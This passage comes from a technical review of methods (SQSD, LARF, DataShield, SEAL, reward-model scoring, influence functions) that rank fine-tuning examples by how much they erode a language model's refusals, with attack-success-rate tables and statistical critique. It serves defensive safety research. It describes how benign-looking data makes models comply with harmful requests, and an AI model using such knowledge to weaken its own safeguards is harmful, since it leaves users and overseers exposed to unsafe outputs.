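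Normalising makes the biggest difference. Without it, the most damaging examples rank in the middle, behind short responses with large gradients. This fits poorly with the theory, because the unnormalised version is closest to the Taylor derivation but has the smallest gap in the table.

The case for the safety direction is weaker than Wang and colleagues suggest. The danger direction alone gives a gap only about four points smaller than the contrast between the two directions, which they describe as essential. It does put S3 and S4 in the wrong order, by ten and a half points, but that is not much more than the variation Fraser and colleagues found between random seeds, and the table above has no repeat runs. The second training run, which takes 7,000 or more steps of DPO, may therefore add very little.

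The starting point seems to matter more. The top group's ASR falls from 71.27% to 38.36% when the starting point is an insensitive model, so the score misses many of the worst examples, although it still finds the safest ones. Wang and colleagues don't say which insensitive models they used. The most useful comparison would use the original chat model as the starting point for both projections. If that worked nearly as well, a developer could skip the pilot run and the search through its checkpoints, and using the danger direction alone would require only one preparatory training run, on 3,000 harmful answers.

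## Scores read from activations or from the text

SQSD needs preparatory training runs and a gradient for every example. Other methods don't compute per-example gradients. Some use the model's activations, which are the numbers a layer computes for each token while the model reads a text. Others give the text to a separate model and use no internal data from the one being fine-tuned. If these scores find damaging examples equally well, computing parameter updates isn't worth the extra work.

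An activation score measures how closely a model's internal state on a training example resembles its state on a harmful answer. It doesn't measure how much training on that example would change the model. For example, training on the model's own answers did far less damage in Fraser and colleagues' experiments, but the activations for those answers could still resemble those for harmful answers.

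The simplest activation score is the one He and colleagues proposed alongside bi-directional anchoring. Wang and colleagues compute it as the highest cosine similarity between the final layer's activation near the end of the response and the activations of ten harmful answers. Li and colleagues' LARF (Layer-Aware Representation Filtering) adds refusals to the comparison and chooses the layer more carefully.

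### How LARF chooses a layer and scores examples

To find the layer that most affects refusals, Li and colleagues used 110 harmless requests containing dangerous-sounding verbs, as in "kill time". Safety-trained models wrongly refuse some of these. The researchers multiplied one layer's weights by 1 + α, counted the refusals, and repeated the count with 1 − α. Calling the two counts c⁺ and c⁻, the sensitivity of layer l is

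k_l = max over α of [c⁺_l(α) − c⁻_l(α)] / α

where α is 0.1 or 0.2. Layer 13 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct had the highest value for that model, 370. A rise from 23 refusals with the layer weakened by 10% to 60 with it strengthened by 10% would give this figure. Layer 13 also came first in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and layer 18 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The reference answers are harmful answers and refusals to the same 100 harmful requests, five from each of 20 categories. LARF takes the chosen layer's activation at the end of each response and averages it over each group, giving r_unsafe and r_safe. A training example z with activation r(z) gets the score

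score(z) = cos(r(z), r_unsafe) − cos(r(z), r_safe)

This method applies bi-directional anchoring to activations instead of gradients, and the refusals matter here too. When Li and colleagues left them out, the 1,000 highest-scoring examples did less damage than with the refusals included, and the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples did much more.

They also checked the choice of layer by fine-tuning Llama 3 on the 1,000 Alpaca examples ranked highest using each layer from 11 to 31. The examples selected using layer 13 produced the highest ASR on all three sets of harmful prompts.

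### Training on the riskiest data, and removing it

LARF looks very effective when a model trains only on the examples LARF ranks highest or lowest. The table shows Llama 3.1's ASR on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, as judged by Llama Guard 3. The original model's ASR was 3.5%.

| 1,000 training examples | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Highest LARF scores | 39.0% | 85.0% |
| Random | 18.5% | 51.0% |
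| Lowest LARF scores | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Highest bi-directional anchoring scores | 12.5% | 50.5% |
| Lowest bi-directional anchoring scores | 3.0% | 29.0% |

Fine-tuning on the examples with the lowest LARF scores made the model safer than it was before. Across three models, two datasets and three sets of harmful prompts, fine-tuning on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples gave the highest attack success rate (ASR), or tied for it, in 16 of 18 comparisons.

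A developer is more likely to remove risky examples and train on the rest. To test this approach, Li and colleagues took 10,000 examples from each of their programming, medical question and mathematics datasets, removed the 2,000 with the highest LARF scores and fine-tuned on the other 8,000. The next table compares the resulting ASRs with those after removing 2,000 at random. The ASRs are measured on DirectHarm4, a set of prompts chosen because fine-tuned models often comply with them.

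| Model | Programming, random → LARF | Medicine, random → LARF | Mathematics, random → LARF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 28.00% → 22.00% | 29.25% → 28.75% | 18.75% → 18.00% |
| Llama 3.1 | 14.50% → 10.25% | 11.00% → 10.25% | 14.50% → 14.50% |
| Qwen2.5 | 37.50% → 31.50% | 25.75% → 20.50% | 26.25% → 25.50% |

The average improvement is 2.7 percentage points. On 400 prompts, the fall from 29.25% to 28.75% is a difference of two answers. The filtering hardly changed performance on the tasks, but outside programming it usually did little to improve safety.

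The results of the two tests are compatible. The top 1,000 Alpaca examples are about 2% of that dataset, and training on them alone concentrates whatever makes them damaging. Removing a fifth of a dataset still leaves whatever damage the other four fifths can do. The first test applied LoRA to all the linear layers, while the second applied it to only two attention matrices in each layer, which probably limited how much any example could change the model. The second test also used a different judge, GPT-4o, and counted only its highest harmfulness rating.

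The second test is more informative for someone preparing a dataset. The first shows that LARF can find damaging examples, but it gives little indication of how much of the model's safety deleting them would preserve.

### DataShield's shift towards compliance

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) think ordinary fine-tuning damages safety by making a model more compliant in general. In *DataShield*, they therefore score each example by how far its response lies in the direction of compliance.

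They take 100 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. With h_l as layer l's activation averaged over the tokens of a response, the compliance direction is

v_l = average h_l(harmful answers) − average h_l(refusals)

To choose a layer, they measure how cleanly this direction separates the two kinds of response:

CAS(l) = v_lᵀ S_between v_l / v_lᵀ (S_between + S_within) v_l

S_between measures the spread between the two groups' averages, and S_within measures the spread of individual responses around their own group's average. The ratio is the share of the total spread along v_l that comes from the difference between complying and refusing. If S_between is 9 and S_within is 1, the ratio is 0.9.

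The highest ratios were at layer 14 in Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 and layer 19 in Qwen2.5. Each is one above the layer used by LARF, but this may only be a difference in numbering, since LARF reads the output of its selected layer. Two quite different procedures selected almost the same layer in all three models, which is good evidence that these layers matter for refusals.

The score of an example is

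CSS(z) = [h(training response) − h(model's own response)] · v̂

where v̂ is the compliance direction at the chosen layer, divided by its length. Suppose v̂ = (0.6, 0.8), the training response has an average activation of (5, 2), and the model's own response to the same prompt has (1, 2). Their projections are 4.6 and 2.2, so the score is 2.4.

Subtracting the model's own response helps because an example that the model would have answered identically scores zero, which recovers some of the information about novelty that LARF lacks. But generating a response to every prompt takes a lot of compute, so Zhang and colleagues subtract the activation at the last token of the prompt instead, and the model's own answer no longer scores zero.

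They support the shortcut by reporting a correlation above 0.9 between average scores for groups of responses and GPT-4's ratings of how compliant the responses were. The groups included acceptances and refusals, some of them stock phrases, so any score that distinguished "Sure!" from "I cannot" would correlate well with the ratings. A better check would be to compare the shortcut with the full calculation on ordinary Alpaca examples.

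### DataShield's ranking results

Zhang and colleagues repeated LARF's first test with the same models and datasets. They also ranked examples by Llama Guard 3's probability that the prompt and response were unsafe. These are Llama 3.1's ASRs on DirectHarm4, where the original model's ASR was 11.00%.

| Ranking method | Alpaca, top 1,000 | Alpaca, bottom 1,000 | Dolly, top 1,000 | Dolly, bottom 1,000 |
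|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataShield | 47.00% | 0.75% | 84.75% | 3.25% |
| LARF | 38.25% | 0.00% | 82.75% | 5.50% |
| Bi-directional anchoring | 28.50% | 4.00% | 75.75% | 31.50% |
| Llama Guard probability | 40.25% | 18.75% | 40.75% | 55.25% |

DataShield's top 1,000 examples gave the highest ASR in 16 of the 18 comparisons, and its bottom 1,000 gave or tied for the lowest in 15. Its lead over LARF was often small. The largest differences were on Llama 3, where DataShield's top Alpaca examples raised the HarmBench ASR to 51.5%, compared with 32.0% for LARF's.

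Removing examples also worked better in these experiments than in LARF's experiments on task data. Llama 3.1 had a DirectHarm4 ASR of 61.75% after training on 10,000 Alpaca examples. Removing the 2,000 examples with the highest DataShield scores lowered this to 32.50%, while removing those selected by LARF lowered it to 39.50%. On Dolly, the ASR fell from 80.50% to 47.00% with DataShield and 50.25% with LARF.

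Zhang and colleagues compared these results with training on all 10,000 examples, so some of the improvement could come from training on less data. The smaller dataset is unlikely to explain most of the improvement, because removing the 2,000 examples ranked highest by GradSafe, a gradient method that ignores the response, left ASRs of 58.25% and 78.75%. Even after DataShield's filtering, the fine-tuned models complied with harmful requests three to four times as often as the original.

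Some of the published numbers need checking. In all 18 comparisons, Li and colleagues report the same ASR for training on the 1,000 examples that SEAL, a rival method, ranks highest as for training on the 1,000 it ranks lowest. This must be a mistake, and Zhang and colleagues reprint almost all of these figures. Their own removal results for Qwen2.5 on Dolly include two rows that are identical to Llama 3 rows. The two papers also differ on which original model had a HarmBench ASR of 3.5% and which had 9.5%, so the Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 figures may be swapped in one of them. These problems don't undermine the large gaps between DataShield's top and bottom groups, but the comparisons with SEAL in both papers cannot be trusted.

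### Does the model still recognise harmful requests?

A fine-tuned model might answer a harmful request because it no longer represents the request as harmful, or because it still does but complies anyway. Zhang and colleagues argue for the second explanation. They built a harmfulness direction by taking the average activation at the end of 100 harmless prompts and subtracting the average at the end of 100 harmful ones. They then gave the DirectHarm4 prompts to Llama 3 before and after ordinary fine-tuning and projected the activations onto this direction and a second one.

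The projection onto the compliance direction rose considerably from the middle layers onwards. The other projection moved slightly towards "harmless" but stayed near zero. After fine-tuning, harmful and harmless prompts still formed separate clusters in a two-dimensional plot of the activations.

These results show that the fine-tuned model still contains information about harmfulness, and that its activations on harmful prompts have moved towards those of compliant responses. They don't show that this shift causes the loss of safety. One could test that by subtracting the shift along the compliance direction while the model answers and checking whether its refusals return. The clusters are also weak evidence that the model uses the information about harmfulness, because information can be present in activations without affecting the answer.

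The before-and-after measurements used only harmful prompts and one model, so the projections don't show that compliance rose in general. The compliance direction comes entirely from responses to harmful requests, and it could partly reflect the wording of refusals. However, it also separates acceptances from refusals of harmless requests, which supports reading it as a measure of general compliance.

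Work on models that take spoken input supports the same explanation. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) fine-tuned three such models on harmless spoken questions. When they took one badly affected version of each model and added an instruction to refuse harmful requests, the attack success rates fell from 65.6%, 24.4% and 30.1% to below 1%. Unless the models had started refusing everything, they must still have been able to tell which requests were harmful.

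Their activation measurements are less convincing. They found that a refusal signal in the later layers weakened after fine-tuning, but for one model, Qwen2.5-Omni, they defined that signal using a single prompt that the original model had complied with.

Roh and colleagues also tested whether closeness to harmful audio predicts damage. For each model, they ranked the spoken questions by the cosine distance between the audio encoder's activations for each question and its activations for harmful requests, then fine-tuned the model on the closest 25%.

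| Model | Original ASR | Random 25% | Closest 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.6% | 5.4% | 58.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2% | 5.2% | 30.1% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7% | 13.9% | 14.8% |

Closeness was a strong predictor for two models and almost useless for the third. The risk was not apparent from the content of the questions, since one of the closest was about when the polio vaccine was developed. For Kimi-Audio, the 25% selected by a separate model that compared only transcripts was even more damaging, with an ASR of 87.1%. Adding café noise to that training audio lowered the ASR to 1.0% without changing the words, so a question's sound can matter as much as its wording.

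### Learning the ranking, or reading only the text

SEAL learns a weight for every training example instead of comparing it with reference answers. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, set this up as a bilevel problem, meaning one optimisation inside another:

choose weights w to minimise L_safe(θ*(w)), where θ*(w) minimises Σ wᵢ L(zᵢ; θ)

The inner problem is to fine-tune on the weighted examples, and the outer problem is to choose weights so that the resulting model still gives high probability to a set of safe answers. The full algorithm trains one model on both the safe and the fine-tuning data and another on the fine-tuning data alone. If an example has a higher loss under the first model, it probably conflicts with the safe data, so the algorithm lowers its weight. SQSD's derivation also ends in a difference between two models' losses. To save memory, the main experiments used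 only the first model, so the update lowers the weight of any example with a high loss.

SEAL worked well when the data contained openly unsafe examples. On harmful prompts, GPT-4 preferred the answers of Llama 3 trained with SEAL over those of Llama 3 trained on all the data in 69.3% of comparisons, compared with 56.3% for a random selection. With only benign data and Llama 2, SEAL scored 52.6% and random selection 53.5%. Shen and colleagues call the benign result a slight improvement, based on an average that includes other prompts, but it gives no sign that SEAL can find the benign examples that weaken refusals.

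The simplest alternative is to have another model score the example's text. Wang and colleagues use a safety reward model, beaver-7b-unified-cost, which takes the prompt and response and outputs a single cost that is higher for more harmful content. They use this cost directly as the risk score. Reddy and colleagues include a similar baseline in which Qwen 3 8B rates each text for safety from 0 to 5.

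These scores can be computed without access to the model being fine-tuned, but they also can't adapt to it. Llama Guard's probabilities select the same top 1,000 Dolly examples for every model. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, training on these examples brought the attack success rate on DirectHarm4 to 82.50% for Llama 3 and 40.75% for Llama 3.1. Training on the bottom 1,000 gave 66.75% and 55.25% respectively, so the ranking correctly identified the more harmful set for Llama 3 but not for Llama 3.1.

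A score based only on text can be useful even when every example looks harmless. A content filter usually makes a yes-or-no decision, so it may pass both an example with a 2% chance of being unsafe and one with a 0.01% chance, but a score ranks them differently. Llama Guard's top Dolly examples did slightly more damage to Llama 3 on DirectHarm4 than LARF's (82.50% against 81.50%). Part of this difference may come from using Llama Guard both to select the data and to judge the answers. The reward model also did well in Wang and colleagues' comparison, where its average S1–S5 gap was second only to SQSD's, while LARF's results varied widely between models.

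### What the scores cost to compute

Activation scores take little computation because they need only one forward pass per example. A gradient also needs a backward pass, which usually takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. For an activation score, the forward pass can also stop at the chosen layer, and each example requires storing only a few thousand numbers, compared with billions for a full gradient.

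The table gives GPU-hours, the running time multiplied by the number of GPUs. Li and colleagues timed the methods on Alpaca with A100 GPUs, and Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 Alpaca examples and the slower L40.

| Method | Li and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LARF | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| DataShield | not tested | 0.5 |
| Bi-directional anchoring | 12 | 3.5 |
| GradSafe | 5.3 | 6.5 |
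| SEAL | 48 | 80 |

LARF used less than a twentieth of the computation of bi-directional anchoring in both comparisons. Zhang and colleagues criticise LARF's search for a layer as computationally demanding, but in their own table LARF runs three times as fast as DataShield. For Llama 3, the search needs about 9,200 responses of at most 32 tokens each, and a developer has to run it only once per model.

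The advantage of activation scores over gradient scores in general may be smaller than the table suggests. LARF took half an hour to score Alpaca's roughly 52,000 examples, or about 29 per second. Reddy and colleagues' gradient method was about as fast per processor, though on faster H100s, so a well-designed gradient score can also be practical for a large dataset. LARF's and DataShield's experiments show that activations can beat two older gradient scores, bi-directional anchoring and GradSafe, but they don't include SQSD, so whether activations can beat a better gradient score remains open.

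## Do the scores separate risky data and predict how much safety is lost?

The LARF and DataShield experiments did not include SQSD, but Wang and colleagues tested SQSD, LARF and four other scores on the same models and data. Earlier comparisons mostly trained models on the highest- and lowest-ranked examples. Theirs also covers the middle of the ranking, which matters to developers because most of a dataset lies there.

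### Five groups, five models

The test uses five groups of examples, S1 to S5, spread evenly down each score's ranking, as in the comparison of SQSD's parts. A separate model is fine-tuned on each group with LoRA for 1,250 steps. All five models then answer the same 550 harmful prompts from CategoricalHarmfulQA, and Llama Guard 3 judges the answers.

If the score works, ASR should fall at every step from S1 to S5, and the gap between S1 and S5 should be large. A score might meet only the second criterion if it finds the worst and the safest examples but puts everything between them in the wrong order.

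Wang and colleagues tested each rival score in six settings, using three models and two datasets. They tested SQSD in twelve, because they ran it with two danger directions, one built from BeaverTails and one from Aegis. The table shows the ASRs for Qwen3-8B on Dolly.

| Score | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQSD, BeaverTails direction | 71.27% | 29.45% | 10.18% | 7.27% | 2.55% | 68.72 |
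| SQSD, Aegis direction | 45.27% | 28.36% | 15.45% | 4.55% | 2.73% | 42.54 |
| Reward model (text only) | 59.82% | 14.91% | 4.55% | 13.82% | 5.45% | 54.37 |
| LARF | 84.18% | 70.91% | 12.73% | 18.91% | 1.09% | 83.09 |
| Self-Inf-N (gradient size) | 48.36% | 34.73% | 7.27% | 36.36% | 20.91% | 27.45 |
| Bi-directional anchoring, gradients | 3.45% | 28.91% | 38.73% | 22.36% | 15.64% | −12.19 |
| Bi-directional anchoring, activations | 9.64% | 16.36% | 52.18% | 27.64% | 25.64% | −16.00 |

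Only SQSD ranks the groups in the right order here, but LARF is better at finding the most damaging data. Its second group did as much harm as SQSD's first, and its last group was the safest in the table. A developer who only wanted to delete the worst 2,000 examples for this model would do better with LARF, which also takes far less computation. Both versions of bi-directional anchoring ranked their least damaging group highest.

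ASR fell at every step in ten of the twelve settings. No other score produced this pattern in more than one of its six settings, and the reward model's one case includes a tie, with S2 and S3 both at 6.00%.

### The danger direction matters

SQSD's gap averages 49.86 points over the twelve settings, compared with 43.76 for the reward model, the next best. SQSD's gap differs greatly between the two danger directions.

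| Model and dataset | SQSD, BeaverTails | SQSD, Aegis | Reward model | LARF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 68.7 | 42.5 | 54.4 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 47.6 | 38.4 | 43.8 | 11.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Dolly | 75.1 | 62.5 | 47.5 | 50.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Alpaca | 65.5 | 41.1 | 54.4 | 59.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 44.9 | 43.3 | 44.4 | −0.4 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 29.8 | 38.9 | 18.2 | −1.6 |
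| Mean | 55.3 | 44.5 | 43.8 | 33.8 |

With the BeaverTails direction, SQSD has a larger gap than the reward model in every row, although the lead on Llama-2 and Dolly is only three prompts out of 550. With the Aegis direction, SQSD's gap is 0.7 points larger on average but smaller in four of the six rows. That improvement hardly justifies the extra computation, since SQSD needs three preparatory training runs and two gradients per example, while the reward model only processes the text.

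The Aegis version still orders the middle of the ranking much better. The reward model tends to identify one very damaging group but order the rest poorly. On Llama-3.1 and Alpaca, its groups scored 70.18%, 7.45%, 34.00%, 15.45% and 15.82%, while those of SQSD with Aegis fell steadily from 49.64% to 8.55%. Which is more useful depends on whether the developer wants to remove a small part of the data or grade all of it.

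Nobody has explained why BeaverTails gives a better direction than Aegis, even though both directions come from 3,000 unsafe examples and the same training settings. Until someone can predict which harmful dataset will work, 44.5 is as reasonable an estimate for a new danger direction as 55.3.

### Whether the rivals had a fair chance

Wang and colleagues' descriptions of the rival scores differ in places from the originals. He and colleagues computed gradients over only the first ten tokens of each response, a limit that Wang and colleagues don't mention when describing the gradient version. The version they describe also subtracts similarity to two sets of refusals, each at full weight, while He and colleagues' formula subtracts a single average. Both differences could affect the ranking, and the gradient method's mean gap in this comparison was only 6.7 points.

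LARF's original formula uses cosine similarity, which ignores activation length, while Wang and colleagues give a formula with plain dot products. LARF's worst results came on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which the original LARF experiments didn't cover. For this model, the search for the most sensitive layer picked layer 11, the first one searched, so an earlier layer might have worked better.

These differences probably don't explain all of SQSD's lead, since LARF's layer for Llama-3.1 matches the original and ASR still didn't fall at every step on either dataset. But the averages overstate the evidence against LARF and bi-directional anchoring as designed. The comparison also slightly disadvantages scores designed to pick out extremes, because it counts mistakes in the middle against them.

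### Other prompts and another measure

The same fine-tuned models also answered the 520 harmful prompts in AdvBench and the prompts in HEx-PHI, a benchmark by Qi and colleagues. The mean gaps for SQSD and the reward model are larger on both benchmarks.

| Prompts | SQSD, BeaverTails | SQSD, Aegis | Reward model | LARF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CategoricalHarmfulQA | 55.3 | 44.5 | 43.8 | 33.8 |
| AdvBench | 61.5 | 55.0 | 53.5 | 34.9 |
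| HEx-PHI | 63.1 | 57.0 | 47.6 | 30.5 |

The ordering is nearly as consistent. ASR fell at every step in nine of SQSD's twelve settings on AdvBench and in nine on HEx-PHI. Wang and colleagues mark ten for HEx-PHI in their table, but in one of those (Llama-3.1 on Alpaca with the Aegis direction) ASR rises from 23.10% at S3 to 26.90% at S4. The rise is small and could easily be noise.

For Qwen3-8B on Alpaca with the BeaverTails direction, the S3 model has an attack success rate of 75.96% on AdvBench, higher than the 70.00% for S1. The same S3 model scored 18.73% on CategoricalHarmfulQA and 27.59% on HEx-PHI, so 75.96% may be a misprint. If it's correct, a model can look fairly safe on two sets of prompts and very unsafe on a third.

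The safety score reflects how harmful an answer is, as well as whether it counts as harmful. By this measure, SQSD's groups were in the right order in nine of twelve settings. Its mean gap was 6.4 points with BeaverTails and 5.7 with Aegis, compared with 5.0 when the reward model ranked the data. That is a good result for SQSD, because the same reward model also rated the answers, which should have given its own ranking an advantage.

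### Chance and sampling error

Five different numbers can appear in 120 orders, only one of which falls at every step, so a score with no predictive value would pass in about one setting in 120. With the BeaverTails direction alone, SQSD passed in five of six. If the six settings were independent, the probability of doing that well by chance would be about one in four billion. They aren't fully independent because they share two datasets, but no reasonable allowance for that would make chance a plausible explanation.

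The individual steps are less secure. If a model has a true ASR of p and researchers test it on n prompts, the standard error of the measured ASR is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For S3 in the first table, p is 0.1018 and n is 550, which gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. For S4 it is 1.1 points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 1.7 points, so the difference needs to exceed about 3.3 points to be clear at the usual 95% level. The observed difference is 2.9 points, or 16 prompts, which could be real but is too small for this test to establish.

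SQSD's twelve settings contain 48 such steps. By the same calculation, 36 are clear falls, 11 are changes too small to distinguish from sampling error, and one is a clear rise. The rise is on Llama-3.1 and Dolly with the Aegis direction, where ASR goes from 21.45% in S2 to 36.36% in S3. Only three of the twelve settings have clear falls at all four steps. The calculation treats the two models' results as independent, but both models answer the same prompts, so the true margin of error is probably somewhat smaller. Calculating it would require the results for each prompt.

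Sampling error could also explain SQSD's second failure, on Llama-2 and Alpaca with BeaverTails, where ASR rose by three prompts at one step and one prompt at another. Counting how often ASR falls at every step treats this failure as equal to the 15-point reversal on Llama-3.1. A rank correlation, or the size of the largest reversal, would be more informative.

### One training run per group

The calculation above accounts only for the choice of test prompts. Training is also random, and Wang and colleagues don't report how much their results vary across random seeds. Fraser and colleagues found a nine-point range across five seeds, so this variation can be large.

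Part of that range came from randomness in the answers, because the tests used temperature 0.7, a setting that lets a model vary its wording. At temperature 0, which removes that randomness, harmfulness still varied with the seed. Results from repeated tests of a single model also varied more after fine-tuning than before. One fine-tuned model scolded the user for a racist request on one attempt and complied on another.

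Wang and colleagues have the model always choose its most probable next token, which removes randomness from the answers but not from training. A range of nine points over five runs suggests a standard deviation of about four, so two runs on identical data would differ by more than 11 points about one time in twenty. The nine-point range was the most extreme case and came from a model with only 1 billion parameters, so the variation for Qwen3-8B may be smaller. Variation is also bound to be smaller when the ASR is close to zero.

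Even by this demanding standard, SQSD reliably puts an unusually damaging group at the top. ASR fell by at least 16.9 points between S1 and S2 in all twelve settings. The order of S3, S4 and S5 is much less certain, because ASR often differs by only a few points from one to the next.

Fraser and colleagues suggest that five runs of one model can be more useful than single runs of five models. Wang and colleagues' main comparison required 210 fine-tuned models. Repeating the fine-tuning on SQSD's five groups with four more seeds, for one model and dataset, would have added only 20.

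They repeated one setting, Qwen3-8B with Dolly and the BeaverTails direction, at different learning rates. ASR fell from S1 to S5 at every learning rate. This is some evidence that the order doesn't depend on one lucky run, although it comes from SQSD's best setting for that model.

### Checkpoints chosen after seeing the results

Wang and colleagues usually computed the danger half of SQSD's score on the most sensitive pilot checkpoint, but they used a different checkpoint in a few settings where scores from the most sensitive one didn't consistently predict the damage. They presumably learned this by fine-tuning models on the resulting groups and measuring the ASRs, which is the test the method is supposed to pass.

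Their list of starting points labels three of the twelve danger checkpoints as ranked third or fourth. The true number may be five. For Llama-2 with the Aegis direction, the list gives step 4,050 as the top choice on both datasets, but their own ranking puts it fifth. The settings divide like this:

| Checkpoint used | Settings | ASR fell at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked | 7 | 5 |
| Lower-ranked | 5 | 5 |

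SQSD failed twice, both times with the top-ranked checkpoint, while every lower-ranked checkpoint gave a perfect order. We would expect this pattern if the researchers kept replacing checkpoints until the order came out right. If every replaced checkpoint would have failed, SQSD's record would drop from ten in twelve to between five and seven in twelve. None of the rival scores had this kind of second attempt.

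Selection can't explain the whole result. If the scores were random and the researchers tried all five candidates in every setting, they would find a perfect order in only about one setting in 24. Qwen3-8B is also a clean test, because all four of its settings use the same top-ranked checkpoint, which came from a pilot run on Dolly. ASR fell at every step on both Dolly and Alpaca with both danger directions.

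The results on AdvBench and HEx-PHI are of limited help with this problem. They use new prompts, so they show that SQSD isn't tuned to CategoricalHarmfulQA, whose prompts Wang and colleagues also used to find sensitive starting points. But the fine-tuned models are the same, so any advantage from choosing a favourable checkpoint carries over. A proper check would choose the checkpoint using one dataset and then report the results on another, whatever they were. Someone applying SQSD to a new model has the same problem, because the only known way to tell that the top-ranked checkpoint has failed is to run the experiment that the score was meant to replace.

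### A rank is not a forecast

Wang and colleagues describe SQSD as quantifying risk across a whole dataset, but they test only the order of five groups. A developer couldn't use that order to predict severity, meaning roughly what ASR to expect after training on a given set of examples.

Groups at the same position in the ranking can do very different amounts of damage. With the BeaverTails direction, the S1 groups led to ASRs from 30.00% to 79.82%, depending on the model and dataset. The S3 groups, in the middle of the ranking, ranged from 2.00% to 37.45%. Training choices matter as much as the data. The S1 group for Qwen3-8B and Dolly produced an ASR of 13.9% at a low learning rate, compared with 71.27% in the main experiment.

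Some of this variation is unavoidable, since a score for one example doesn't account for how long the developer will train. But Wang and colleagues could have checked whether the scores predict severity by fitting a curve from average SQSD score to ASR on one dataset and measuring how far off its predictions were on the other. They don't report each group's average score, or whether groups with similar scores did similar damage in Dolly and Alpaca.

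Training on data from the bottom of the ranking isn't entirely safe either. After Qwen3-8B was trained on the S5 groups from the BeaverTails version, its average safety score fell from about 5.0 to 3.70 with Dolly and 3.43 with Alpaca. The paper says that low-risk groups should have a negligible effect, which is nearly true by ASR (2.55% with Dolly and 3.27% with Alpaca) but not by safety score.

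### A good order of groups can hide a weak score

The S1 to S5 test measures the combined effect of 1,000 examples, not the effect of each one, and averaging over that many can make a weak score look precise.

Suppose a score has a correlation of only 0.3 with the damage each example does, both follow a bell curve, and the damage from different examples adds up. Splitting a dataset of 5,000 examples into fifths by score, from S1 (highest) to S5 (lowest), will almost always put the five groups in the right order, because the errors within each fifth largely cancel out. Yet a random example from S1 will do more damage than a random example from S2 only about 58% of the time, and more than one from S5 only about 73% of the time.

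So the groups can be in perfect order from S1 to S5 even if S1 contains many harmless examples and S5 contains some very damaging ones. This may be acceptable for deleting data in bulk, but it would matter more to someone who wanted to inspect the ten highest-scoring examples or reject a customer's upload because of a few high-scoring examples.

The damage from a set of examples may also differ from the sum of the damage each does alone. A hundred examples of one style might remove a model's refusals even if any ten of them would do nothing. SQSD groups examples by the direction in which they push the model, so S1 may well contain examples that reinforce each other, and the test can't separate this effect from each example's own contribution.

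### Do influence estimates match retraining?

The most direct way to check a single example's score would be to retrain the model without that example, but random variation between training runs makes this impractical. Researchers who study influence estimates have faced the same problem for years and disagree about how well these estimates work in large language models.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave a mostly negative answer in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They mixed 20 harmful examples into benign Alpaca data and fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and Mistral-7B with LoRA. They then took harmful answers from the fine-tuned models and used each method to identify the training example that had most influenced each one. With 230 benign examples in the mix, plain gradient similarity on Llama-2 picked a harmful example 0.1% of the time, compared with 8% for random choice.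 Two methods that use the Hessian scored 0.3% and 7.3%, while comparing activations scored 97.7%.

The researchers assumed that the harmful examples were the influential ones instead of measuring each example's influence by retraining. That is reasonable for the group, because the model trained on the mixture had an ASR of 90.48%, compared with 0.48% for the one trained on benign data alone. It's less clear for individual examples, because any one of 20 similar harmful examples might be dispensable, in which case its leave-one-out effect would be close to zero. The task also favours activations, which are good at matching texts on similar subjects.

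Li, Zhao and colleagues offered three explanations for the failure. First, they argued that the standard approximations to the Hessian have almost no effect in models this large, so the methods reduce to comparing gradients. Second, fine-tuning doesn't reach the settled end point that the theory assumes. The third explanation, which is relevant to SQSD, is that changes in parameters may not correspond to changes in behaviour. Benign and harmful training moved Llama-2 equally far from its starting point (0.13 in their units), but only the harmful training made it unsafe.

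That result counts against measuring risk by how far a model moves. It doesn't refute SQSD, which divides out that distance and uses only the direction of each update, but it means the method depends entirely on the choice of directions.

### Exact influence, at a price

Later work suggests that the problem lay more in the approximations than in the idea of influence. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates each example's effect exactly, to first order, by working backwards through every step of a training run. To test it, Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the training data and retrained, repeating this for many random subsets. They then computed the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for chance.

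The correlation was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, fine-tuned with LoRA on three instruction datasets including Dolly. Two established methods did no better than guessing. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, an open-source library for this kind of analysis, found a similar pattern when they retrained the small model GPT-2 400 times.

| Method | What it uses | Rank correlation with retraining |
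|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every training step | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few segments of the run | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | One checkpoint and an approximate Hessian | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | One checkpoint and compressed gradients | 0.184 |

SQSD is closer to the bottom of this table than the top because it takes each gradient at a single checkpoint. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) studied small models learning arithmetic. Multiplying gradients at one checkpoint gave correlations near zero, while MAGIC gave correlations of 0.57 to 0.99 on the same short stretches of training.

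Such low correlations are compatible with SQSD's success. Random subsets that differ in 1% of the data produce nearly identical models, so the tiny differences between them are very hard to predict. S1 and S5 are as different as the ranking can make them, so even a crude score can separate them easily.

MAGIC's accuracy also depends on fixing the random seed and the order of the data, which developers can't usually rely on. Ilyas and Engstrom fix both, so they predict how one particular run would have gone. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of training text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, and the rankings were almost uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.09). Patterns for whole types of data did persist, with worked examples and simple arithmetic facts over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks in every run.

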